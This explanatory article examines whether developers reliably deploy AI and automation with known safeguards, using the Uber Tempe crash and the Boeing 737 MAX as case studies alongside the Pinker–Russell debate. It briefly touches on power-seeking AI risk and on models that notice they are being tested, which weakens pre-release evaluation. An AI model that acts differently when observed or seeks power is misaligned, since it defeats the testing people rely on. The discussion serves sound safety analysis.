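# AI and automation systems deployed with missing or disabled safety features

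## The argument from developer competence and how the record can test it

Companies sometimes deploy AI and automation systems without a safety feature that they knew about, or that their competitors already had. Uber tested a self-driving car on public roads with emergency braking switched off. Boeing sold the 737 MAX airliner with a piece of flight-control software that relied on a single sensor. Other cases involve chatbots, social media ranking software, and tests that AI laboratories ran on their own models in 2026. These cases also bear on a dispute about much more capable AI. Some researchers fear that people could lose control of such a system, with catastrophic results. A common answer is that anyone competent enough to build one would make it safe before releasing it.

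According to the argument from developer competence, people who can build a powerful AI system will also be able and willing to test it and make it safe before using it. Developers have been releasing AI and automation for years, so this claim can be checked against their record.

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the reasons for thinking that advanced AI systems might seek power, that they might obtain it, that catastrophe could follow, and that people might build and deploy such systems anyway. The argument from developer competence disputes only the last claim, so someone who trusts developers can accept the others. Deployment here means putting a system where it can affect people outside the company that developed it. This includes a trial on a public road or on a computer connected to the internet, even if the company calls it only a test.

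### Pinker's argument

The psychologist Steven Pinker made this argument in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay in the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*. He criticizes stories in which an AI system follows an instruction too literally, such as flooding a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level, or turning human bodies into paper clips when asked to make paper clips. Pinker calls these stories self-refuting because they depend on a machine that is brilliant enough to rewire brains but can't understand a request, and on builders who can design an all-powerful AI but are foolish enough to give it control of the universe "without testing how it works".

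Pinker's ridicule rests on a factual claim that engineers treat AI like any other technology. They develop it in steps, design it to satisfy several conditions at once, test it before use, and keep adjusting it for performance and safety. His evidence is the history of accidents. Around 1900, Western societies tolerated shocking rates of death and mutilation in factories, homes and transport. Governments and engineers then used accident statistics to bring in regulations, devices and design changes, and death rates from such accidents fell by more than 95 percent (often 99) from their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. Pinker credits a culture of safety and complains that prophets of AI disaster write as if none of this had happened.

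Pinker made the point more sharply in a debate with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (2020). He argued that nobody designs a car only to get from A to B as fast as possible, and that cars also have brakes, a steering wheel and a muffler. He cited Russell's own remark that engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down; they just call it building bridges. On this view, safety is part of the job, and a builder skilled enough to do the rest will manage safety too. Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, used the same example in a 2019 online exchange, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, asking "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?"

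The fall in accident deaths is good evidence that rich societies learn from accidents, but much weaker evidence about what developers do before first use, because the learning Pinker describes depends on statistics about accidents that have already happened. He also credits governments alongside engineers, so some of the improvement may have come from rules that made companies do what they had not done voluntarily. LeCun concedes part of this. He notes that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts, and he expects mistakes with AI as well, though not ones that threaten humanity's existence.

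Pinker has kept up the dispute. In September 2026, he stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous" in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), though its standfirst describes the dangers of AI as real. In November, he set out to separate AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). Between the two, the blogger Scott Alexander replied with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026), which lists Pinker's past doubts that language models would keep improving and shows how newer models proved them wrong, one after another. This is a fair criticism of Pinker's forecasts, but it doesn't refute the argument from competence, since better models are, if anything, further evidence of their builders' skill.

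### The incentives for safety

Pinker's version of the argument assumes that builders have common sense, while another assumes only that they look after their own interests. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith presents this second version, and then questions it, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He starts by observing that a technology can be hard to make safe without many people using it unsafely. If nobody could build planes that reliably stayed up, people would usually not fly. If household robots tended to kill cats, the visible result would be a robot company struggling to make a profit.

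Unsafe products also bring public anger, regulation and cost. Carlsmith cites estimates that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, with tens of billions more in cancelled orders. In extreme cases the product endangers its makers too, so everyone involved in creating a doomsday virus has a strong reason to keep it in the laboratory. Carlsmith expects even quite irresponsible developers to test a system extensively before deploying it. He adds that fierce competition among drug companies has not produced a race to the bottom on safety, possibly because markets, regulators and courts have raised minimum standards.

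This version is harder to dismiss than Pinker's because it can hold even if some developers are foolish or cynical. If it is right, developers should be more cautious when the stakes are higher. A defender can therefore discount a chatbot that insults its users, because little was at risk, but not so easily an unsafe airliner. The Boeing figures show how large the penalty for an unsafe product can be, but the prospect of that penalty did not prevent the crashes, which is awkward for the argument. Carlsmith himself argues that competition, and harms that fall on outsiders, can outweigh the incentives for safety.

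### Russell's reply

Russell had answered Pinker by name in 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He wrote that the "culture of safety" also produced Chernobyl, Fukushima and runaway global warming. His deeper objection was that such a culture works only when people point out ways a design could fail and then find ways to prevent them, so citing it as a reason not to raise the alarm about AI removes what makes it work.

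In the Future of Life Institute debate, Pinker said he favors testing systems and anticipating failures but objects to exotic stories about the end of the species, which he does not count as ordinary engineering. He thought fear of nuclear power had done more damage than the accidents. He also allowed that perhaps he had "overestimated the common sense of the AI community". His 2019 essay describes what engineers do, but in the debate he says what they should do, that "we ought to test the living daylights" out of a system before giving it control over anything. Neither side disputes that recommendation. Only the essay's claim about what engineers do can be checked against cases like Uber and Boeing.

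Russell doubted that testing could be relied on so heavily in any case. He pointed out that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of arithmetic examples and still missed a fault in the circuitry, and an AI system acting in the world is far harder to check than a chip. More recently, the news site Transformer, in *Yoshua Bengio*, relates a warning from the International AI Safety Report, to which 100 experts contributed, that testing before release is becoming harder because models are increasingly aware of being studied.

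Russell's most direct counterexample came from LeCun's own employer, Facebook. LeCun had argued that one would have to be extremely stupid to give a powerful system the wrong objective, and had mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell pointed out that it stopped because clicks were the wrong objective. By then, the system had been choosing what billions of people read. LeCun found the episode reassuring because the company noticed the problem and changed course. Both readings fit the facts, because Russell is asking whether developers get the objective right before deployment, while LeCun is content if they can fix it afterwards.

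### Three claims in one

Part of the trouble is that the argument from developer competence bundles together claims that can come apart:

1. Developers know which safeguards their system needs.
2. They install those safeguards before deployment.
3. They keep the safeguards working when a deadline, a rival or an impatient customer gives them a reason not to.

Pinker's premise about gifted builders mostly supports the claim about knowledge. It gives little support to the other two because intelligence and motivation are different things. Pinker makes this point about machines, to show that a clever AI need not crave power: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." It applies equally to companies, since a company may have the skill to make a product safe without wanting to pay for it. To show that companies would pay, the argument has to rely on the incentives Carlsmith describes.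 Carlsmith does not think skill guarantees safety either. He notes that it is easier to build a plane that flies than one that flies safely in many conditions, and easier to write an email program than a secure one.

Different evidence would count against each claim. If a developer leaves out a protection because nobody in the company thought of it, although others in the trade had used it for years, that counts against the claim about knowledge. If the company's own engineers discussed the protection before launch and the product shipped without it, the company knew about the protection but failed to install it, which counts against the claim about installation. If someone turned off an installed protection to get a smoother demonstration or an earlier release, the first two claims hold and the third fails.

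An unforeseeable failure is not evidence about whether developers apply what they know. LeCun's jetliner crashes are an example, if no engineer of the day could have known why the wings would come off. Such crashes are evidence against the stronger claim that competent developers are enough to make a new technology safe, which Russell attacks when he discusses the limits of testing. Unless the two claims are assessed separately, a critic can attribute every accident to negligence and a defender can excuse every one as bad luck.

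How the record can test the argument depends on how strong the argument is meant to be. Pinker called handing an untested system control of the planet so "self-evidently moronic" that engineers need no warning against it. If the claim is that developers always use known safeguards, one good counterexample refutes it. If they only tend to use them, the claim can be true despite many counterexamples, and a list of accidents cannot measure that tendency because the safeguards that worked left no accident to report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, moderating between LeCun and Russell, suspected that this distinction was their real disagreement, since LeCun might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem and Russell, with humanity's survival at stake, was not.

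### What to ask of each case

The relevant cases, then, are those in which a developer went without a known safeguard, meaning a protective feature, test or limit that the developer knew of, or that was standard among its peers, before the system went into use. A car's lack of seat belts is considerable evidence about its maker if every rival had them, but no evidence if no car had them yet. The Pentium is a borderline case. Russell says that formal verification, a method of proving mathematically that a circuit does what its designers intended, would have caught the fault. But its absence counts only if Intel's engineers had considered it for this circuit or other chipmakers were already using it routinely.

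A known safeguard can be absent in three ways. It is missing if the developer never built it. It is disabled if the developer built it and then switched it off or narrowed what it covers. It is overruled if it gave a warning, such as a bad safety test result, and someone in charge set the warning aside. A warning that changes nothing protects nobody, but this kind of absence is easy to overlook because the safeguard was formally in place the whole time.

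Four questions sort the cases:

1. Which safeguard was absent, and in which of these ways?
2. Did the developer know of it beforehand, or was it standard elsewhere?
3. What would having it have cost?
4. Who decided to go without it, and on what ground?

A safeguard can be expensive, delay a launch, raise false alarms or make a product less pleasant to use, and a developer who weighs these drawbacks honestly may be right to leave it out. An omission that saved only an afternoon's work is stronger evidence against the argument from developer competence.

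The last question follows Carlsmith, who splits a decision to deploy into what the decision-makers believe about the system and which costs and benefits they care about. An executive who reasonably believed that another layer of protection would catch the error made a factual mistake. One who expected harm and deployed the system anyway made a different kind of choice, which more skill would not have changed. Sometimes nobody will have decided, because each team assumed that another was responsible for the safeguard. Such cases still count against the argument, which depends on competent organizations as well as competent engineers.

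Hindsight can distort the answers to all four questions. After a crash, the missing part looks obvious, and the memo that asked for it stands out in a way it did not when it was one of many. Russell gives an example of a question that nuclear engineers ought to raise: what if the molten sodium in these pipes met the water on the turbine side? A careful design team will raise many such questions and act on only some of them, and most of the rest will never matter. The useful evidence therefore dates from before the event: test logs, internal messages, earlier incidents, rivals' products, and cost estimates. A specific warning about the part that later failed is stronger evidence than a general worry about safety, and a company's statements after the accident are poor evidence of what it knew before. A developer's decision was not necessarily careless because it ended badly, or sound because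 a year passed without an accident.

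## Uber's test car with emergency braking switched off

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, had added its own sensors and software to the car, a Volvo XC90. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee whose phone was streaming a television show, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake.

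The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash for twenty months, with access to the car's sensor logs, video of the operator and Uber's own records. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), differs in important ways from the story most people know.

### The popular version

The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018 says that Uber's software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed emergency braking. Uber told the NTSB that it did not enable emergency braking while the computer was driving, to avoid erratic behavior by the car. It relied on the operator to step in, but the system had no way to alert her.

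News stories confused this with a separate fact, that Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in automatic braking. Fortune's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn’t Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018) attributes the car's failure to brake 1.3 seconds before impact to the disabled Volvo system. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's short summary, *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop*, credits Volvo's system with detecting the emergency, although that system was not running.

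According to the NTSB's final report, Uber's software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. The software could brake in an emergency, but only under conditions that this one did not meet, and it sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB found several narrow decisions behind this rather than a single reckless one. Most had a reason that an engineer could defend, which makes them harder to dismiss as mistakes only a foolish company would make.

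### The last 5.6 seconds

The car observed the road with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software sorted each object into a class (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other") and predicted its path from two things. One was the usual goal of that class, so that a vehicle in a lane would carry on along the lane. The other was the object's tracking history, meaning the positions at which the sensors had already detected it. The NTSB reconstructed what happened from Uber's logs:

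| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary; not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and next lane, alternating |
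| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; one-second suppression of braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; alert sounds and software plans a gentle slowdown |
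| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

Herzberg was crossing from the car's left to its right. A few successive positions would have shown her moving toward the car's lane, but the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever it changed the object's classification. When it reclassified her as "other", it treated her as stationary. When it kept her classified as "vehicle" or "bicycle" long enough for a second reading, it treated her as traveling along the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. In both cases, it did not predict that she would be in the car's path until she was almost there.

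The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because it assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing only from a person's observed movement, and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

Uber's software did not account for jaywalkers, although the company knew to expect them. It trained its operators to watch for them on a closed course with motorized dummies. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

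By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around Herzberg, and the software registered an emergency. This triggered what Uber called action suppression, in which the software withheld all braking for one second or until the operator took over, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The software did not alert the operator when this period began. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that it did, but the final report contradicts this.

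When the second was up, the software could brake at up to 7 meters per second squared (m/s²), with the braking increasing by no more than 5 m/s² each second. If braking within those limits would prevent the collision, the car would brake as hard as they allowed. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently, rather than brake hard to make the crash less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, having slowed from 44 mph mostly because it was planning to turn right at the next junction. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

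### How much Uber's limits on braking cost

A rough calculation, for illustration only, shows how much speed the car could have lost. At 1.2 seconds before impact it was traveling at 43 mph, or 19.2 meters per second, and had about 22 meters to go. If it had braked at a full 7 m/s² from that moment, its speed on reaching Herzberg would have been

$$v = \sqrt{19.2^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 22} \approx 7.8 \text{ m/s},$$

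or about 17 mph instead of 39. It would also have arrived roughly 0.4 seconds later, in which time a person walking covers another half a meter or so. Todd Humphreys, who commented on the preliminary findings for the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, estimated that braking could have brought the car down to 24 mph and given Herzberg a better chance of surviving.

The 17 mph figure is too low because it ignores the delay before the brakes take effect and Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up. That limit was 5 m/s² per second, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, longer than it had. With the limit included, the same calculation gives an impact speed of 31 to 35 mph. With the looser limit Uber adopted after the crash, 20 m/s² per second, it gives 22 or 23 mph.

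So removing the one-second suppression would have achieved little by itself. The cap on how abruptly the car could brake mattered at least as much, though accounts of the crash give it far less attention. The car could brake harder than any of these settings allowed. In police tests on that stretch of road, it slowed at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s².

### Volvo's collision avoidance

The XC90 came from the factory with a system called City Safety, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver of an imminent collision, and brake automatically if the driver did nothing. Uber set up the car so that City Safety worked when a person was driving and switched off whenever Uber's software took over. Volvo gave Uber the access it needed to do this.

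After the crash, Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.1 seconds later. Even with no response from the driver, the simulated car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to get clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

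These results call for caution because Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at a constant speed. The car was also going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which City Safety's pedestrian function was meant to work. According to the specifications the NTSB lists, the system could reduce speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian, which is hard to reconcile with impacts below 10 mph.

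Physical tests support the general result, however. Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either missed the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it. The European New Car Assessment Programme had tested another Volvo with the same generation of technology, which avoided a crossing adult at speeds of up to 37 mph.

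The NTSB concluded that a standard XC90 might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, though this doesn't establish that Volvo's system would have saved Herzberg. The more damaging finding was that Uber had disabled Volvo's working system and replaced it with software that was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions.

### The operator as the main safeguard

The NTSB judged that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her, rather than any of this. She at first told investigators that neither of her phones had been in use, but records from the streaming service showed otherwise. She looked down toward the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

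An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and from then on Herzberg was where a driver would normally look. Full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car short of her. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's conduct as a contributing factor, because she crossed outside a crosswalk with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood.

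In *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, argues that every prototype will regularly make dangerous mistakes. He therefore places the main fault in the choice of safety driver and the procedures around her, and treats bad software as a secondary cause. This is a good objection to blaming the Tempe crash mainly on the disabled emergency braking, because if the software is bound to fail, a test program depends on having someone ready to catch the failure.

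Uber also bore responsibility, because it set the procedures for its test drivers. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried a second person, who sat in the passenger seat and used a laptop to record anything unusual the car did. In September and October, Uber gave both jobs to the driver, who now recorded events on a tablet. Uber told the NTSB that the tablet had made the task simple enough for one person, and that the change allowed it to run more cars. The driver therefore had no colleague beside her who might have spotted a hazard or noticed that she was watching television.

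Uber also had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, retraining nine and dismissing nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash, and she had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

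Her lapse was serious, but of a predictable kind. People watching a mostly reliable machine tend to stop paying attention, which is known as automation complacency. The NTSB cites decades of research on it, in settings from air traffic control to ships. The effect gets stronger as the machine improves, because the person sees fewer failures. The agency had already blamed drivers' overreliance on automation for a 2016 crash in Williston, Florida. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the software driving.

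Uber told operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, partly to keep them alert, but it hardly ever checked whether they did. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable" and that managers had been complacent too. Testing had been going well, so they decided they could do without a second person.

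The unit employed more than 1,000 people, but none of them had safety as their main job. It had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager with no experience in the field. This helps explain how decisions that looked tolerable separately could together leave so little protection. The limits on braking made sense only if the operator was alert, and Uber then made it less likely that she would be. Someone responsible for the overall risk might have noticed the conflict.

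### Testing Uber's reasons against what it changed

Uber suppressed braking because of false alarms. A car that brakes hard for a harmless object can cause an accident, and Uber's incident records make the concern plausible. They list 37 crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not report how many of these followed sudden braking. It accepted that a short suppression could be technically reasonable in a system still under development.

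False alarms are a weaker reason for the rule against braking hard to soften a crash. That rule applied only after the software had spent a second checking whether the hazard was real. If the software still predicted a collision, braking gently protected against a false alarm only when the check had also failed.

Uber dropped both rules after the crash. It shortened the suppression in stages, tested the effects, then removed it. It also let the car brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash, and reported no increase in false alarms. This shows that Uber could have had emergency braking if it had been willing to test more slowly. It doesn't quite prove that the original concern was mistaken, because Uber was now testing at no more than 25 mph instead of 45 and had improved other parts of the software.

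Uber switched off Volvo's system for technical reasons, which Volvo agreed with. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also could not prioritize one command over the other if both systems signaled it to brake. Uber solved the first problem by changing the frequency of its own radars, and worked with Volvo to solve the second by setting rules for which system took priority. Uber kept Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking on when it resumed testing on public roads on December 20, 2018.

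The whole job therefore took nine months at most, while Uber was also making many other changes. That is a significant delay for a company racing its competitors, but much less serious than a death and the suspension of the entire program. Other protections needed no new engineering. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, which it could have done at any time before.

Uber also installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, set up an independent safety department, and allowed any employee to request a halt to testing. It changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when the classification changed and to include crossing the road midblock as a possible goal for pedestrians. When Uber ran the crash data through its September 2018 software, the simulated car identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original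 moment of impact and braked in time. Uber wrote this software knowing about the crash, so the result is poor evidence of how the car would have handled a situation Uber had not anticipated.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, adds that before the crash Uber had planned technical and operational changes, but it does not specify them. If they included the braking rules, Uber's engineers had seen the weakness and the company kept testing at 45 mph while it waited for the fix.

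Uber may also have turned off emergency braking partly to impress its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a ride planned for around April 2018, according to employees and documents cited by Business Insider. Braking for obstacles that weren't there would have made the ride less smooth. This explanation is less certain than the technical reasons, because the NTSB's final report does not include it and the employees were anonymous members of a unit with a reputation for infighting.

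No law prevented Uber from switching off automatic braking. Federal standards did not require it, and Arizona did not ask companies to apply for permission or describe their safety measures if a person was in the car. Carlsmith suggested that regulators may be part of what keeps competing companies careful. Uber faced almost no such regulation in Tempe, so the case is a fairly direct test of what a developer does when left to its own judgment.

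### The warning five days earlier

Efrati, in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*, reported that Robbie Miller, a manager in testing operations at Uber's self-driving unit, emailed the unit's leaders five days before the crash to warn them that the software was dangerous and the backup drivers lacked proper training. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) quotes Miller's claim that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018), whose headline gives the wrong month for the crash, quotes his objection that the cars should not be "hitting things every 15,000 miles".

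These numbers are hard to reconcile with the 37 incidents in a year and a half that Uber reported to the NTSB. Damage every other day would mean about 14 incidents in February alone. Miller may have been counting minor scrapes, or damage to cars under manual control, which Uber's list for autonomous mode would have left out. His email is better evidence of what he recommended than of the accident rate. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that he asked Uber to put a second person back in each car.

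The sender, whose job was to run the tests, had asked for a specific safeguard that was missing on the night of the crash. His email went to the head of the unit and to other executives and lawyers, so Uber can't claim that nobody there had thought of it. Five days is little time for a large company to act on an email, so this doesn't show that executives had rejected his advice.

### What happened to the operator and the unit

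Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment, and Newsday (2023) reported a sentence of three years of supervised probation. The Las Vegas television station KTNV reported that, under the plea agreement, the charge would become a misdemeanor if she completed probation. Khosrowshahi told employees at a 2018 meeting that "we have screwed up" (Business Insider, *'We have screwed up'*).

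Uber closed its Arizona operation two months after the crash and went back to testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. In 2020, after Uber had spent about five years and $2.5 billion on the program, Efrati reported that the car could not drive more than half a mile without a problem. A manager had written to Khosrowshahi to raise concerns "before a disaster befalls us". Uber sold the unit to Aurora, another self-driving developer, at the end of that year.

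Defenders of the argument from developer competence could point to the program's failure and reply that Uber may simply not have been very good at building self-driving cars, in which case the crash tells us little about more capable companies. This reply has some merit, but the safeguards missing in Tempe did not depend on solving self-driving. Volvo had already built one of them, and another was a person in the passenger seat. Uber could also test its technology on a public road before it had succeeded in building it.

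## The Boeing 737 MAX and its reliance on one sensor

Two almost new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, 13 minutes after takeoff, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, six minutes after takeoff. Commercial aviation is the industry most likely to have the culture of safety that Pinker describes. Boeing had been selling 737s for half a century, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve each new model before it carries passengers, whereas Uber's self-driving unit had no safety department and faced almost no regulation.

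Most of the evidence about what Boeing knew comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's report on its 18-month investigation. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report and could choose the most damaging messages from about 600,000 pages of records, but the messages and test results it cites date from before the crashes.

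### What MCAS did

Boeing built the MAX to compete with Airbus's A320neo. It gave the aircraft larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them in a different position, which made the nose tend to pitch up in some conditions. If the nose rises too far, the wings can stall, losing much of their lift. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS was meant to make the MAX handle like its predecessors when the nose was too high (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*).

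MCAS, the software, relied on the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. When a sensor indicated that this angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It did this without any command from the pilots and could do it repeatedly.

The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. A single bad sensor could make the software push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally, and this happened on both flights. MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight while the pilots struggled against it, and four times on the Ethiopian flight.

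### The missing redundancy

Aircraft designers rely heavily on redundancy, a second, independent layer of protection that works when the first one fails. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020) stated that the 737 MAX's reliance on one sensor contradicted long-standing engineering principles and an FAA requirement. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the aircraft complied with the regulations, so the legal point is in dispute, but Boeing already knew the engineering principle.

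Comparing the sensors needed no extra hardware, since both were already on the aircraft. When the two sensors disagree, software can't determine which is right, but it can keep MCAS off. The aircraft would then lose MCAS, which matters only if the nose also rises too high. That is a much smaller danger than software that keeps pushing the nose down by mistake.

Boeing also counted on the pilots as a layer of protection. It expected them to recognize a malfunction and counter it, and two switches in the cockpit could cut the electrical power that MCAS used to move the stabilizer. The day before the Lion Air aircraft crashed, a refurbished sensor that a mechanic had just installed gave false readings in flight and set off MCAS. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, realized what was happening and told the crew to use the switches, and they landed safely.

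The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches, so the next crew lacked information that might have saved them. The episode gives some support to Boeing's view that pilots could handle the failure, but this crew was lucky to have an extra person to diagnose the problem.

### A more powerful system and the warnings about it

Boeing had early evidence that pilots might react too slowly if MCAS activated by mistake. In a simulator in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond to such a problem within four seconds. One pilot's reaction doesn't establish how pilots in general would perform, but airline pilots who had never heard of MCAS were unlikely to do much better.

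According to the House committee, the result of this test appeared in at least six internal Boeing documents on the requirements for MCAS between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no evidence that Boeing shared the result with the FAA, airlines or pilots. Boeing replied that it had no obligation to give the FAA those documents.

In December 2015, a Boeing employee asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". In March 2016, the program's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, and its chief project engineer, Michael Teal, approved a redesign that gave MCAS more authority to move the stabilizer at low speed, so that the aircraft would meet the FAA's requirements for behavior near a stall. The change made a false activation more dangerous, but Boeing didn't redo its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed.

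More warnings followed a test flight in June 2016, during which MCAS worked against the pilot's adjustments. One employee warned about faulty sensor readings, but colleagues, particularly test pilots, discounted the danger. Another engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague answered, "I don't think this is safety," except that a pilot fighting MCAS could gradually end up with the stabilizer badly out of position, which is close to what happened in both crashes.

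These warnings concerned the part that later failed, but not all of them reached the people in charge. Teal, the chief engineer, told the committee that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He said he had relied on the program's engineers, none of whom he directly supervised. If his account is accurate, he did not knowingly accept the risk. Boeing's employees had the relevant knowledge, but the company did not bring it together when the decision was made.

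### Why pilots did not know about MCAS

Boeing had promised airlines that pilots who already flew the previous 737 could switch to the MAX without simulator training. Its 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines required a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA demanded such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and an option on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

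MCAS, a new system that moved the aircraft's controls by itself, threatened this plan. In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe it as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". That year, managers turned down an engineer's request to check the measured airspeed against a computed value, which Boeing already used on its 787. They objected to the cost and to the risk that the change would require simulator training.

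On the day Leverkuhn and Teal approved the MCAS redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not determine whether Boeing had coordinated the two actions. In August 2016, the FAA provisionally accepted computer-based training, which it estimated would take about two hours. When some foreign airlines later asked about simulator training, Forkner opposed it and talked at least one out of it.

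Boeing said that pilots did not need to know about MCAS. Even after the Lion Air crash, it told the FAA that MCAS did not affect pilots' knowledge or skills, or flight safety. This position is hard to reconcile with Boeing's reliance on pilots as the backup. Indonesian investigators concluded that nobody had told the Lion Air pilots how to respond quickly to an MCAS malfunction (Euronews, 2019).

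### The sensor disagreement alert

Another feature, an alert called AOA Disagree, should have told pilots when the two sensors disagreed. Boeing had made it standard on every MAX, but the software linked it to a separate display that airlines could buy as an option. The alert did not work on planes without that display, which made up more than 80 percent of the fleet.

The fault was originally accidental. Boeing publicly blamed its software supplier, although it had tested and approved the software itself in July 2015 without noticing the fault. Boeing discovered the problem in August 2017, three months after the MAX entered passenger service, and decided to postpone the repair until 2020 to coincide with the launch of a larger version of the aircraft.

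Boeing also drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. A year after discovering the fault, it gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with alerts that did not work.

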